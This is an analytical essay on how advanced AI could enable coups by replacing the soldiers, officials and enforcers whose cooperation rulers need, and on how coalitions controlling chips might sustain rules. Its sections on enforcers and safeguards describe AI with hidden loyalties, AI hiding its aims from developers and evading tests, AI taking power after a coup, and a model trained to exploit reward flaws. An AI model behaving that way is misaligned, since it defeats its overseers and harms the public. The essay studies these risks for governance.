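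Refusals spread because soldiers watch one another. Tom Davidson summarises Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in an August 2025 interview with Daniel Filan (AXRP podcast, episode 46). The book argues that most soldiers in a coup want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army is already with them. If nobody contradicts them, a tenth of the army can defeat a majority that would have preferred the old government. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so the need for soldiers' cooperation doesn't always protect the public.

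Civilians can also refuse to cooperate with a government. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because so many people were unwilling to. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people as well.

### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

*AI-enabled coups*, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a small group seize a country. All three assume AI that is far more capable than today's and better than top human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design.

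A leader could openly make AI workers loyal to him personally. Presidents and chief executives already have authority over the institutions that would use these systems, so they could present obedience to them as part of the normal chain of command. During a military crisis, a president might argue that armed robots must obey the commander-in-chief, and opponents who warned of a coup would seem to be delaying the country's defence. Even without robots, loyal AI in the civil service could help him watch and prosecute opponents.

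AI systems could instead have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company has the best opportunity to arrange this, particularly if AI has replaced the employees who would have noticed. Systems with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the systems they help to build, including military ones. But Davidson sees serious obstacles. Someone might test a stored copy years later and find the loyalty. An army would also use hundreds of different systems, and its own reviewers would be looking for sabotage.

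Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that nobody else can match. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, and their senior staff could reserve the strongest models for themselves. They could use these models to outmanoeuvre opponents, break into military systems or develop their own weapons. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself, and thinks its most obvious use would be to get loyal AI into the army and government.

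He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent but calls the number "very made up". The argument is more useful as a list of things that would have to go wrong than as an estimate of probability.

### What machines can do at the end of 2026

Software can already do much of the surveillance and paperwork that enforcement requires. It can match faces across cameras, transcribe phone calls, search millions of messages and draft an order to freeze a bank account. *AI-enabled coups* warns that cheap AI labour could let a leader use neglected legal powers selectively against opponents. The leader would still need police to make arrests, but not thousands of clerks and analysts to decide whom to arrest.

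Physical enforcement still takes people. Some drones can steer themselves to a target, but people choose the target and load, move and repair the drones. No robot can reliably search a house, control a crowd or run a prison. *AI-enabled coups* cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production, but they would need to become much more capable before they could do this work.

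Even partial automation could help a ruler keep an illegal plan secret. Suppose each person involved independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. With 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With 50 people, it is about 61 per cent. But the remaining 50 could be harder to replace, and each could have more power to stop the plan. This could be true of a few technicians who maintain a national surveillance system, for example.

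### Whether AI would refuse an unlawful order

Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but militaries design today's AI systems to follow instructions and leave questions of legality to human operators, according to *AI-enabled coups*. If the operators were removed and the design stayed the same, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Davidson said on AXRP that current American law might allow military robots to be programmed to obey the president alone, though he thinks this would go against the Constitution's intent.

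*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for order it. The paper is especially concerned with agents that exercise government power. It calls agents that would break the law out of loyalty "AI henchmen".

Some developers have published rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, instructs them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed, which applies Hume's point to software. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A government that wanted an obedient system could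 also retrain an open-weight model.

Requiring an AI to follow the law is hard to define when people disagree about what the law requires. If the AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writers would have too much power. If it always deferred to a court, the judges could use it to stage a coup. If it interpreted the rules on its own, someone might find a loophole that no human official would take seriously. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend testing systems on a very wide range of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

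A ruler might also change the law first. Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary, where leaders weakened the checks on their power step by step. AI that followed the law perfectly would enforce each new law passed by a legislature the ruler controlled.

Filan raises the opposite worry, that AI could enforce the law too faithfully. The American colonies broke British law when they declared independence, and an automated British army might have stopped them. Davidson agrees that this is a difficulty. Once a country automates its army, the software will determine in advance which side the army takes in a constitutional crisis, even if no one considered the question.

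Refusal alone may not stop a coup. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10 per cent of the machines if the other 90 per cent did nothing. In Manila, some soldiers refused to fire, but others joined the rebels and gave the crowds an armed force to rally around. Designers could build machines that defend the lawful government, but those machines would have to decide which government was lawful, and a mistake could start a war.

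### Enforcers with aims of their own

A ruler who dismissed his human guards would depend completely on whatever replaced them. Hume used the Mamluks, the slave soldiers of Egypt's sultans, as his example of a despot's guards. The sultans valued them partly because they had no local ties to compete with their loyalty. In 1250, Mamluks killed the sultan and took power.

Filan raised a similar objection for AI. If a company head can give an AI a hidden loyalty, then AI can hide its aims, and the company head should worry that it is hiding some from him too. Davidson replied that the company would have better tests than outsiders. It could train the AI to pass the outsiders' tests but never show it the company's own, so passing the company's tests would still be evidence that the AI was loyal. Davidson also expects hidden loyalties to become possible before AI can deceive its developers unaided,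 because a company could put a huge research effort into creating one, while an AI with its own aims would have to get past each test unprepared.

Filan thought that even a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about the AI's loyalty should deter someone who already has a comfortable life. How much it deters him depends on how badly he wants power. Suppose he values his present position at 100 and losing everything at zero. With a disloyal AI as the only risk, he would attempt a coup if he valued ruling at more than about 105 (100/0.95). If the coup also had a 50 per cent chance of failing and leaving him with nothing, that threshold would double to about 210. The ordinary risk of failure could therefore deter him much more than the risk of a disloyal AI.

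Davidson conceded that a plotter would probably need to get his AI into the army faster than his competitors, and that fear of hidden aims in the AI would discourage this. A cautious ruler might also keep some human guards, since copies of one model have the same flaws and could all turn on him at once.

The objection is less reassuring for everyone else, because a ruler who wrongly trusted his AI would go ahead with a coup. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that such a coup might succeed for a while before the AI took power for itself.

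### Countries that import AI

Countries that buy frontier AI may face some of these dangers before the countries that make it. A developer's home government can inspect and regulate the company, but a legislature in a small importing country may have no way to find out who ultimately controls a model. Rules meant to protect the developer's fellow citizens may not protect foreigners. A foreign government or company might also help a local leader seize power in return for minerals or market access.

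Outside help of this kind has precedents. The United Fruit Company, an American business with large estates in Guatemala, lobbied Washington against the country's elected government, which the CIA helped overthrow in 1954. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

These examples make imported surveillance a more plausible early danger than imported robot armies. Soldiers in poor countries cost much less than $18 an hour, so governments there have less reason to replace them with robots. Davidson is more worried about countries that are already autocratic, including China and Russia, because their leaders have fewer checks to remove. Suppliers could refuse to sell AI to such governments or could build in safeguards against coups, but he expects this would only delay the problem,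 since China could sell them its own AI.

A controlling coalition could use a dependent foreign ruler as an enforcer. If his police relied on models it hosted, the coalition could offer to keep the models running as long as he enforced its rules. Carvalho compares the power to deny a country critical AI applications to a national strike. The ruler would have good reason to look for another supplier, but his citizens would have little say in the bargain.

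### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against each of the routes they describe. All of them could fail.

| Safeguard | What it would block | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve orders to large groups of armed machines | One leader using them to seize power | The approvers join the plot, or the leader replaces them |
| The army buys AI from several suppliers | One developer's hidden loyalties spreading through the whole army | The suppliers all rely on the same underlying model |
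| Independent auditors examine models, training data and code | Deployment of AI with hidden loyalties | The developer is better at hiding them than the auditors are at finding them |
| Developers secure models against their own executives | Secret tampering and private use of models without safeguards | The executives control the security staff |
| Several independent groups have access to powerful models | One group using AI that nobody else can match | More people can misuse or steal the models |

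The benefit of using several suppliers depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of hidden loyalties. The chance that both do is 0.25 per cent if the risks are independent, but 5 per cent if both copied the same flaw from a shared model. Davidson suggests letting one company's AI control a robot while another's can shut it down. That would stop a disloyal controller, but a disloyal shutdown system could disable the army while a small force took the capital.

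Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could send the model questions but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Auditors therefore need much more access than ordinary customers get. Auditing would also be much harder if a company were trying to keep a loyalty secret than it was in this experiment.

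Sharing access conflicts most directly with a controlling coalition's aim of keeping its best models from rivals. But withholding those models also makes it easier for a few of the coalition's own members to gain exclusive access. For dangerous capabilities, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest a compromise in which auditors, safety institutes and several branches of government all have access, and each monitors how the others use it. They would also avoid putting all frontier development into one national project unless other risks required it. Davidson thinks a very well-designed project could still be safer than the present arrangement, in which few outside checks restrain company heads.

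A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they would still help against people who would seize power only if it were easy. A president who had to dismiss the auditors, cancel a second supplier's contract and rewrite the rules of command would give officials and soldiers several chances to object while he still needed their cooperation.

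## How rules can hold without police

AI could replace many of the people who enforce rules, but some rules need no enforcers because anyone who broke them would be worse off. A small group that wrote such rules would not need an army or a loyal police force, but it would have to keep obeying more worthwhile than disobeying for everyone else.

### Cheating once and paying for it later

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does. Suppose two countries share chips and models on condition that neither trains a forbidden model. Each earns 3 a year if both keep the rule and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If they played only once, both would cheat.

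Repetition changes the result. Suppose that a country never again shares anything with a partner that has cheated, so a cheater earns 5 once and 1 every year afterwards. Let w be the weight a country gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the rule for good is worth 3/(1 − w), and cheating is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Keeping the rule is at least as good when

w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

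The payoff of 1 is what a country earns after it loses access to its partner's AI and must rely on what it can build or buy elsewhere. If a better substitute, such as an improved open-weight model, raises that payoff to 2, the threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 2/3. A payoff of 2.5 raises the threshold to 0.8, and at 3 exclusion no longer punishes the country.

The weight w also depends on whether the country expects the game to continue. A patient government might give next year a weight of 0.95. If it also sees a 40 per cent chance each year that somebody will gain a lead so large that sharing no longer matters, its effective weight is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. That is enough to make it follow the rule when exclusion would leave it with 1, but not when exclusion would leave it with 2. A widespread belief that the AI race will soon have a permanent winner could therefore cause a rule to fail,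 even if the belief is false.

Slow detection has a similar effect. A cheater who goes unnoticed for two years collects 5 twice, and the condition becomes w² ≥ 0.5, so w has to be at least 0.71. If the cheating goes unnoticed for three years, w has to be at least 0.79.

In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) doubts that repetition can sustain cooperation on AI, because the theorems require patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe perfectly. These conditions are too strict, since cooperation can survive an uncertain end date and imperfect monitoring as long as the players learn enough about one another's behaviour. But the objection has some force, because AI developers keep much of their work secret and several expect the next few years to be decisive.

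### A shared definition of wrongdoing

The two countries in the example agree on what counts as cheating, but real parties often don't. A group that can't agree on whether someone has broken a rule will struggle to punish the offender together. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, see this as the main problem that law solves. They argue that law doesn't require a government with a monopoly on force, as is commonly assumed, and point to ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and California during the gold rush as places that had legal order without a specialised enforcement agency.

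*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) sets out the full formal model, which has one seller and two buyers. The seller can save money by delivering something worse than promised. No court can make the seller pay, so a buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for a while.

Suppose the seller charges each of two buyers 10 a year and spends 5 per buyer to deliver properly, so cheating one buyer saves 5. If the seller values next year's profit at 0.9 times this year's, a one-year boycott by the victim costs it 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than the saving. A boycott by both buyers costs 9. Cheating therefore pays unless the buyer who wasn't cheated joins the boycott.

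Suppose the good is worth 20 to that buyer, and the seller has a chance to cheat on one delivery in five. The buyer earns an average of 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 a year without any deterrence and 10 with complete deterrence. Joining the boycott costs the buyer 6 this year but could bring it up to 4 more each year from then on, which is worth up to 36 today at a weight of 0.9.

But the buyers have different ideas of what counts as bad delivery, and neither knows the other's view. They need a third party, such as a court or a council of elders, whose public rules on what counts as a wrong both can consult. These rules won't match either buyer's own view exactly. With these numbers, the second buyer joins if the rules cover at least a sixth of the wrongs it cares about (6/36). If it gives next year a weight of only 0.7, they have to cover about 64 per cent. The buyer who starts the boycott needs a closer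 match, because it boycotts alone at first and can't be sure that anyone will follow.

A small group can therefore propose the rules, and the first mover can tilt them somewhat in its own favor. If it tilts them too far, the others won't help punish anyone who breaks them. In the model, the order ends if even one buyer fails to join a boycott, because everyone takes this as a sign that the rules no longer serve that buyer.

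### Could a small group's rules qualify?

Hadfield and Weingast derive the features such law needs by asking what a buyer would have to know before joining a costly boycott. The first, which they call universality, requires the rules to serve everyone whose help is needed to punish offenders. The other seven are about how the institution works. The table compares them with the American chip and model rules of 2026.

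| What the law needs | Why those who punish need it | American AI rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | They have to recognise the same breaches | Officials published the November chip rule, but the terms of the June letters to Anthropic came out largely through the press |
| Clarity, with one final interpreter | They have to reach the same verdict | The November rule left "significant" compute undefined in one provision |
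| Stability | A boycott pays off only over many years | Washington repeatedly changed its policy on chip sales to China |
| Prospectivity, and decisions that match the published rules | They have to predict future verdicts | Officials said a 2023 rule already covered some rentals that companies had thought legal |
| Generality | They need to know how the rules apply to new cases | The November rule sets a general threshold, but the June order named one company's models |
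| Neutral, impersonal reasoning | The verdict can't depend on who gives it | Washington alone judges whether another country's export controls are good enough |
| Public reasoning and an open process | They can explain circumstances nobody else knew about | Officials invited comments on the November rule after it took effect |

The United States can enforce its rules at home even if they fall short on these features, because it has police and courts. Abroad, it depends on data-centre operators to turn customers away, and those operators are in much the same position as the second buyer.

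Any small group could publish its rules and define its terms. Neutrality would be much harder, because the group would be judging disputes to which it was a party. It could hand those disputes to an independent court, as long as it accepted the verdicts it disliked. Stability would also be difficult. The group could promise not to change the rules, but others would have little reason to believe it if it could rewrite them whenever it liked.

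Universality is a weaker constraint than the name suggests, because rules enforced by boycott only have to protect the people whose participation is needed. Hadfield and Weingast consider a third buyer whom the boycott doesn't need. If the first two buyers belong to an elite and the third is a peasant, the rules can protect the elite and ignore the peasant. Control of a chokepoint could put most of the world in the peasant's position. If three companies could stop a data centre from getting chips, their law would only have to satisfy the three of them. It could be clear, stable and neutral in how it treated them while letting them take whatever they liked from everyone else.

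This works only if the few can punish without help. Smuggling cases suggest that chip suppliers need help from honest resellers, data-centre operators and customs officers in other countries. People whose interests the rules don't serve have no reason to report a breach, and some would earn money by helping someone break the rules.

A ruler with fully automated enforcement could do without people to help enforce the rules. Hadfield and Weingast observe that an authority able to enforce anything it wanted could also do without generality, stability and the other features of decent law. If they are right, rulers maintain decent law partly because they need other people's cooperation, and replacing human enforcers would remove that reason.

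### The judges of the medieval fairs

Economists' best-known example of law without police is the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant might never meet the same partner twice, so a cheat had little to fear from his victim. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled how private judges could deter such cheating.

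In their model, a merchant pays the judge a fee before each deal to learn whether the other party has any unpaid judgments. If the other party then cheats him, he can pay to bring a case. Only merchants who made the enquiry can sue, which gives them a reason to keep asking. The judge can award damages but can't collect them. A guilty merchant pays anyway, because future partners would otherwise hear about the debt and refuse to deal with him honestly.

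The system doesn't need every merchant to know every other merchant's history, but checking a history reduces what a merchant earns. Suppose an enquiry takes 0.5 from a merchant's payoff in each round of the earlier game. Honest trade then brings 2.5 and cheating brings 4.5, while a merchant nobody trades with still earns 1. The threshold for w rises from 0.5 to (4.5 − 2.5)/(4.5 − 1), or about 0.57.

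Historians doubt that the fairs worked this way. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that the counts of Champagne provided courts and officials who could compel payment, and finds no evidence of private judges of the kind in the model. *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (Sachs, 2006) describes an English fair whose court belonged to a local abbot under a royal grant and could seize a debtor's goods. *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (Kadens, 2012) disputes that medieval merchants shared a uniform body of commercial law.

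The model still shows that a registry of unpaid judgments could be enough in principle. AI suppliers could keep a similar registry of data centres that had broken the rules and check it before each sale. But the fairs are poor evidence that such a registry has ever worked on a large scale without officials who could seize property.

### The Montreal Protocol

Better evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each would ordinarily prefer to let the others bear the cost.

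The negotiators added trade limits that required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, to stop selling to them. The economist Scott Barrett (2003) argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that these limits made a country's incentive to join depend on how many others had joined. An outsider has little reason to join while few countries belong, because it can still trade with almost everyone, but once most countries belong, staying out means losing most of the market.

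Suppose there are 101 countries of equal size, and each gains 1 a year from every country it trades the restricted goods with. Members trade these goods only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. A member also loses 20 a year by giving up the chemicals. If m of the other 100 countries have joined, a country gets m − 20 by joining and 100 − m by staying out. Joining is better once m is above 60, even for a country that doesn't care about the ozone layer. Below 60, members have a reason to leave, and the treaty could collapse.

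The treaty therefore had to start large. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. Richer members later set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, and those countries also had ten extra years to comply. China and India joined after members agreed to create the fund. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

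Belfield's plan to sell chips only to states with certified regulation has much the same design, and the United States and its allies already have more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. But a rival supplier outside the agreement would weaken the incentive to join. In the example above, if China offered every outsider chips worth 30 a year, a country would gain from joining only if more than 75 of the other countries had joined.

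CFCs were also easier to give up than frontier AI would be. Chemical companies developed replacements that cooled refrigerators nearly as well, whereas a government that agreed not to train frontier models would have no comparable substitute. Barrett also cites an official estimate that the treaty would bring the United States benefits worth more than a hundred times what it spent, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States, the leading country, would have wanted to cut its own emissions even without a treaty.

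The treaty had no police of its own, but it still relied on governments that did. In 2018, scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then closed illegal producers, and emissions fell. Enforcement also depended on the fact that anyone could measure the chemical in the air, and a training run leaves no comparable trace.

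### Why people obey

People also keep rules when no one is watching and no partner would punish them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities were legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed, reported breaking fewer laws. Belief in legitimacy predicted their behaviour better than how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly, even when the outcome went against them.

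Tyler relied on what people said about themselves, and law-abiding people may think better of the police. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed later research and concluded that it had not established that fair treatment causes people to obey. The offences Tyler studied were also minor. People who keep to the speed limit out of respect for the law might not give up a billion-dollar project for the same reason.

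If legitimacy does have an effect, it works like an extra cost of breaking a rule. Call it m. The condition for obedience becomes

p × L + m > g.

If breaking a rule gains a target 10 and carries a 10 per cent chance of a sanction that would lose it 40, the expected loss is only 4, and the threat alone doesn't deter it. If the target would also lose 7 in self-respect or support at home, its total expected loss is 11, so it keeps the rule. This second loss, m, can also be negative. If voters admire a government for defying foreign dictation, breaking the rule brings it an additional gain.

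Rules imposed by a small group would probably cause resentment, because the people who had to obey them would have had no part in making them and might see the group exempt itself. The American chip tiers and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have both caused this kind of resentment.

Imposed rules can gain acceptance later if they work well and treat people fairly. Most people had no part in making the laws they live under, but they usually have some way to change those laws or appeal to a court. A group that wanted the same willing obedience from outsiders would have to offer them the same options, and each appeal it allowed would reduce its control.

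### Two tests from AI companies

AI companies have made several promises that nobody can enforce. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed this pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

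This is what we would expect from the repeated game. In the earlier example, a player who keeps the rule while the other breaks it earns 0, the worst outcome in the game. Anthropic's competitors hadn't promised to pause if Anthropic did, and they would have lost nothing by carrying on. Under the revised policy, Anthropic might still pause in the situations where it would lose least by doing so. A one-sided pledge is about the weakest form a rule can take, although one company's decision can't confirm the theory, and a company may still pause for reasons of its own.

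President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and keep models from hacking into other systems.

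Trump called his AI accord "morally binding". It imposes no legal duties or penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Several executives attended the meeting with Trump without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and AMD's Lisa Su, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

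The accord meets Hadfield and Weingast's standard that rules be public, but it lacks the shared way to classify breaches that they also call for. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor. One company's auditor could approve controls that another's would fail, and the other signatories would have no agreed verdict to act on. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which could partly solve this problem.

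The accord also doesn't ask anyone to punish an offender, although Nvidia, one of the signatories, could. It sells chips to the others and could delay an order from a company that ignored its auditor. But Nvidia would lose revenue, and American competition law would make it risky for the signatories to boycott an offender together. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) says that even sharing safety information can raise competition problems and thinks the companies need a third party to handle it.

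The first sign of follow-up came on 3 December 2026, when officials met representatives of the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. After two months, the companies were still taking part and had replaced vague promises with dates that outsiders could check. But none of the deadlines had arrived, so the meeting is evidence that the companies were still cooperating, but not yet that their controls work.

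If the companies meet the deadlines, it will probably be because the accord asks for little they wouldn't want anyway. A developer whose model breaks into a stranger's computer faces lawsuits and angry customers. The accord's measures might also later become law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so the signatories have a chance to shape any future regulation. A promise not to train larger models would be much harder to keep.

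Ball proposes giving companies a stronger reason to join. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers who volunteered for stricter oversight, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. As in the Montreal Protocol, members would get something outsiders don't. But the protection is valuable only because courts can make an unprotected company pay damages, so the voluntary scheme would still depend on compulsory enforcement.

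### Rules that coordinate and rules that take

Some rules mainly help people do something they already want to do together. Drivers want to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else because they would endanger themselves by driving on the other side. AI could have many rules of this kind, such as a common format for reporting accidents or a standard test that every country accepts.

A small group could have a lot of influence over such rules, because the parties may agree that they need a standard but disagree about which one. Suppose a country values its own preferred safety test at 8, the group's test at 6, and having no common test at 2. If the group announces its test first and most others adopt it, the country will follow, since 6 is better than 2. The group could also attach conditions that reduce its test's value to the country from 6 to 3, and the country would still accept.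 If the conditions reduced the value to 1, the country would do better to refuse.

A ban on training frontier models deprives a country of something valuable, so the country would gain by breaking it, this year and every year after. The threat of exclusion could still hold such a ban in place if the country had no good substitute for what it would lose and expected the coalition to notice a breach quickly. Both conditions become harder to meet as algorithms and rival chips improve.

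The intermediate cases are the most promising for a coalition. Most governments probably want to keep terrorists from using AI to design a pathogen, though each would prefer that others pay for the precautions. As with CFCs, a coalition could make joining worthwhile by reserving chips for members and helping poorer ones with the costs. It would need to threaten countries less because they would already want the result.

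Without force, a small group could sustain rules that coordinate others, and could write them somewhat in its own favour. It could sustain a rule that takes something important from others only while losing access to its models or chips would hurt them more than obeying. Control of frontier models might provide that leverage for months, because followers catch up quickly. Control of chips could provide it for years, if the suppliers kept acting together and the rule stayed modest enough that governments would rather obey it than pay for their own chip industry.

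## Whether the controlling coalition would hold together

A coalition can deny chips to a rival only if all its members refuse to sell, and refusing costs them money. The coalition also needs the companies that make the chips and models to cooperate with their governments, and those companies depend on their engineers.

### Why a supplier might leave

*On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues, 1983) defines a stable cartel as one that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

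Suppose countries A, B and C each make a machine that a rival needs for its chip factories, and any one of them could supply all the machines the rival wants. Keeping the rival without machines is worth 20 a year to A, 15 to B and 5 to C, which fears the rival less. The first country to sell would earn 12 a year. A and B do better by refusing, but C would lose only 5, so it leaves the coalition and sells the rival the machines.

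A and B would lose 35 between them if C sold, so they could afford to pay C 8 a year to stay. But B might then claim to be tempted too, and ask A for money. A and B could instead threaten C with a loss of 8 if it sold, which would cost them nothing if C believed the threat.

Suppose a fourth country, D, learns to make the machine and doesn't fear the rival. If D joined the coalition, it would lose its sales to the rival and gain nothing. Once D supplies the rival, A and B no longer benefit from refusing to sell, so they have a reason to leave.

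A coalition in the real supply chain can withstand more defections, because a chip factory needs many kinds of equipment and the coalition can stop it by withholding any one that has no substitute. But this also gives each supplier an excuse to keep selling. A Japanese toolmaker can argue that its sales do no harm as long as the Dutch withhold their best machines, and a Dutch toolmaker can make the same argument about Japan.

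### CoCom

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a coalition like this, called the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods that members agreed not to sell freely to communist countries. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Any member could veto another's request for an exception, but CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

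America's allies wanted to trade more with communist countries than America did, and they often got their way. In 1954 they secured a much shorter list of restricted goods. CoCom restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union until May 1957, when Britain announced that it would drop the extra restrictions and most other members followed. In 1982, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up within months.

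Companies could also cheat while their governments stayed loyal. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The export papers described a simpler machine that CoCom allowed. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in December 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial.

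A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, roughly $16,000, and gave two employees suspended sentences. The US Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products for three years and excluded Toshiba itself from government contracts. Toshiba's chairman and president had already resigned. CoCom's monitoring had missed the sale, but the United States could still punish the seller because Toshiba depended on American customers.

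CoCom lasted because its members feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection. They dissolved it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can't veto one another's exports.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China before its allies had agreed to do the same, so American toolmakers risked losing business to Dutch and Japanese competitors. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July. Dutch controls followed in September and covered the most advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet.

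Chinese companies bought heavily while they could. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Many of the machines they bought were older models that the Dutch controls still allowed.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would restrict most of the remaining deep ultraviolet machines and stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. If allies did not adopt matching rules by a deadline, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives the deadline as 150 days, while Hindustan Times gives eight months.

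The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond American territory "unacceptable" and prefers to decide on licences case by case. ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue from China in 2025, though China's share fell to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. ASML's finance chief told investors that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent.

The United States is in A's position here and the Netherlands is in C's. The American threat is stronger than it was in the pipeline dispute, because ASML's machines contain American parts and many of its largest customers operate in the United States. The threat could well secure obedience for several years. But Chinese toolmakers are moving into D's position. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that their share of equipment sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

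The pressure also gives allies a reason to depend less on the United States. In December 2026, ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other companies launched a coalition to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese technology, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The companies plan European chip design centres, cloud services and AI infrastructure.

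### Pax Silica

The nearest equivalent to CoCom for AI is Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other things AI needs. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints, although the State Department presented it as more about AI than chips.

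The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) describes protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure as a "shared endeavor". The signatories resolved to set up working groups and reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies". They did not agree on penalties, give one another a veto or promise to refuse any sale.

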